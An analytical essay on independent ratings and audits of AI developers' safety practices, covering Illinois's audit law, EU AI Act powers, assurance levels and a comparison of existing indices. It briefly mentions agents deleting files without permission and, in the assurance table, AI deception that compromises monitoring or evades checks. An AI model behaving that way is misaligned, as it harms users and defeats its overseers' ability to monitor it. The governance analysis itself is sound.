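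Companies that do well will still advertise the most flattering part of their results. A rater could license its logo only to companies that show the complete result, its date and the model version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of its audit, with the auditor confirming that the summary is fair.

Such limits would somewhat reduce the rater's publicity and licence income, and would not easily stop a company from truthfully quoting one published number. The rater can make such quotes less effective by writing its own short summary of every result, which gives journalists and buyers something better to quote.

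### Keeping a rating up to date

Once every company meets a criterion, that criterion no longer helps readers choose between companies. Suppose a scorecard has ten equally weighted criteria and every company passes the same eight. A company that fails the other two still scores 80%, which looks respectable even though only those two criteria distinguish the companies.

The rater can move the eight easy criteria to a list of minimum requirements and add harder ones to the score. It should keep checking the old criteria, because companies might otherwise abandon the practices they cover. Changing the criteria makes scores harder to compare from one year to the next, as happened with the transparency index in 2025. Scoring companies under both the old and new criteria for one round would solve most of this problem, but it would take extra work.

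A rating can also become outdated when developers adjust a model's training, safeguards or tools after release, as they often do. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. They would monitor a model's behaviour continuously, review major releases as they happen, and examine the company's management once or twice a year.

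Nobody has yet agreed how much a model must change to lose its rating. If every update cancelled the rating, a developer might delay a safety fix to keep its grade, so urgent fixes would need a grace period. If the developer decides which changes matter, it may keep an old grade for a much riskier model. The EU's code has one possible test, though developers apply it themselves. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an earlier one on relevant benchmarks (within a negligible margin), creates no materially different risk scenarios, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

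The best test of any safety rating is whether highly rated companies later have fewer incidents. For severe harms, this test could take a very long time. Suppose five companies have good grades and a 2% chance each of a serious incident in a year, while five others have bad grades and a 10% chance each. After five years, there would still be about an 18% chance that the badly rated group had no more incidents than the well-rated group.

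Raters could learn faster from smaller failures, such as agents that delete files without permission. But a company that monitors its models carefully will find and report more of these than one that doesn't. Raters would need to combine companies' reports with information from customers, researchers and whistleblowers, and adjust for how many people use each model.

### One grade or several, one rater or several

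Single grades are easy for buyers to compare, but averaging hides differences that may matter more. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave Meta a D+ overall and Z.ai a D−, but for current harms it gave Meta a D− and Z.ai a C−. A buyer concerned mainly with current harms should therefore rank Z.ai above Meta.

Averages also let companies make up for weak safety plans with good disclosure. Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety. If each company's overall grade were capped at its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This rule would draw attention to serious weaknesses, but it would hide every difference among those six.

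When MITRE published only separate results, vendors invented their own totals. A rater can instead publish the separate scores with one official total, explain the total's weights, and let readers change them, as Gartner does in the interactive version of its chart.

Using several raters protects readers from one rater's mistakes if the raters err independently of each other. If three such raters each judge a company correctly 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three rely on the same document and therefore make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and their agreement will make readers too confident. Raters therefore need to collect at least some of their evidence separately.

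Adding raters raises costs and makes more work for the companies being rated. If companies can choose their raters, competition may reward the most lenient ones, as some research on bond ratings suggests. Having several raters is most useful when an independent body assigns them and they all publish their results.

### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thoroughly a rater investigated. "We found no serious problems" means much less after three weeks with one model than after a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

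| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Several months or more | More of the model's workings, test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
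| 3: High | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all companies with highly capable general-purpose models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if significant investment began soon.

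The proposal requires auditors to be paid by a source other than the company only at level 3 and above. This leaves the usual conflict of interest in place at the two levels described as achievable soon, where auditors also depend most on the company's word.

Greater access can make evaluators less independent. An evaluator who can examine internal models is less likely to miss or exaggerate a danger, but the company can threaten to end that access. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to see its problems as its staff do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "in appropriate contexts", which leaves companies much of the choice. A legal right of access would remove the threat, and rotating evaluators would make them less likely to adopt the staff's views, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

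### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone furthest towards such a right in the United States. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. The law applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so it spares small developers the cost.

The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign a report that lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and any material violations. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

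These rules would provide compulsory coverage, access and some published reasons. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The audit clause doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client or expressly ban an auditor from selling the company advice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that the state can charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. A similar charge could pay for audits, but the law doesn't provide for one.

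*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits will mostly check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. A company with vague promises could pass more easily than one with demanding ones, so passing an audit isn't the same as earning a high safety grade. The audits would still provide evidence about whether companies keep their promises, which SaferAI's scores lack.

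The company also decides what to redact. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, but under the audit clause even state officials are entitled only to a redacted report. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2029 the state will publish anonymised totals. The state could check whether companies with good grades had fewer incidents, but outside raters won't be able to, because the totals won't identify the companies.

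*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that Illinois's audit law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. The 2028 start leaves some time to create one, and a guaranteed market should attract new firms. It could also attract firms that sell quick, shallow audits, and Illinois has no specialised body to inspect their work. The penalty for a repeated violation is at most $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

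Other American lawmakers have been more cautious. New York removed a similar audit requirement from its AI law after months of negotiation. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have the federal government license auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a comparable system, according to DLA Piper (2026). Licensing would help exclude unqualified auditors, but under the federal draft, developers would still hire the auditors.

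### What the European Union can already demand

The EU's rules are stronger on access and penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to the most advanced models for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual revenue, which is $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

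The code of practice requires companies that sign it to have outside evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. An evaluator must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management. The code also calls for giving evaluators enough time, with 20 business days suitable for most evaluations, and access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

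Companies can avoid the outside evaluation if their model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception may matter a good deal while so few evaluators exist. Signing is also voluntary. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed, but Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not. The Commission's enforcement powers also cover companies that haven't signed.

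The European Commission prefers to start with private discussions about compliance, so its work may make models safer without giving buyers a rating they can read. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on confidential reports from whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over the most advanced models took effect despite that delay.

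### How the current ratings compare

None of the main AI ratings uses a common fund with assigned raters, and none has yet shown that its highly rated companies or models later have fewer serious incidents. The ratings differ more on the other features.

| Rating | Useful features it has | Main features it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | No fees from companies, coverage they cannot decline, separate domain grades | Published grades and weights from each reviewer, hidden tests of its own |
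| SaferAI's framework scores | Published reasons for every criterion | Full separation from advice, checks that companies keep their promises |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Correction of errors without a veto, replacement of easy criteria | Coverage of every major company, any direct measure of safety |
| Arena | Changing questions, published scoring code and some votes | Independent payment, and (when auditors examined it in 2025) publication of every private entry |
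| Gray Swan's tracker | Hidden tests, publication of every result, tests of new releases | Separation from its business with the developers it rates |
| AILuminate | Hidden questions, with practice questions open to everyone | Independence from member companies, tests of how agents act |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | No fees, access to internal information, published reasons | Coverage the company cannot decline, publication free of company redactions |
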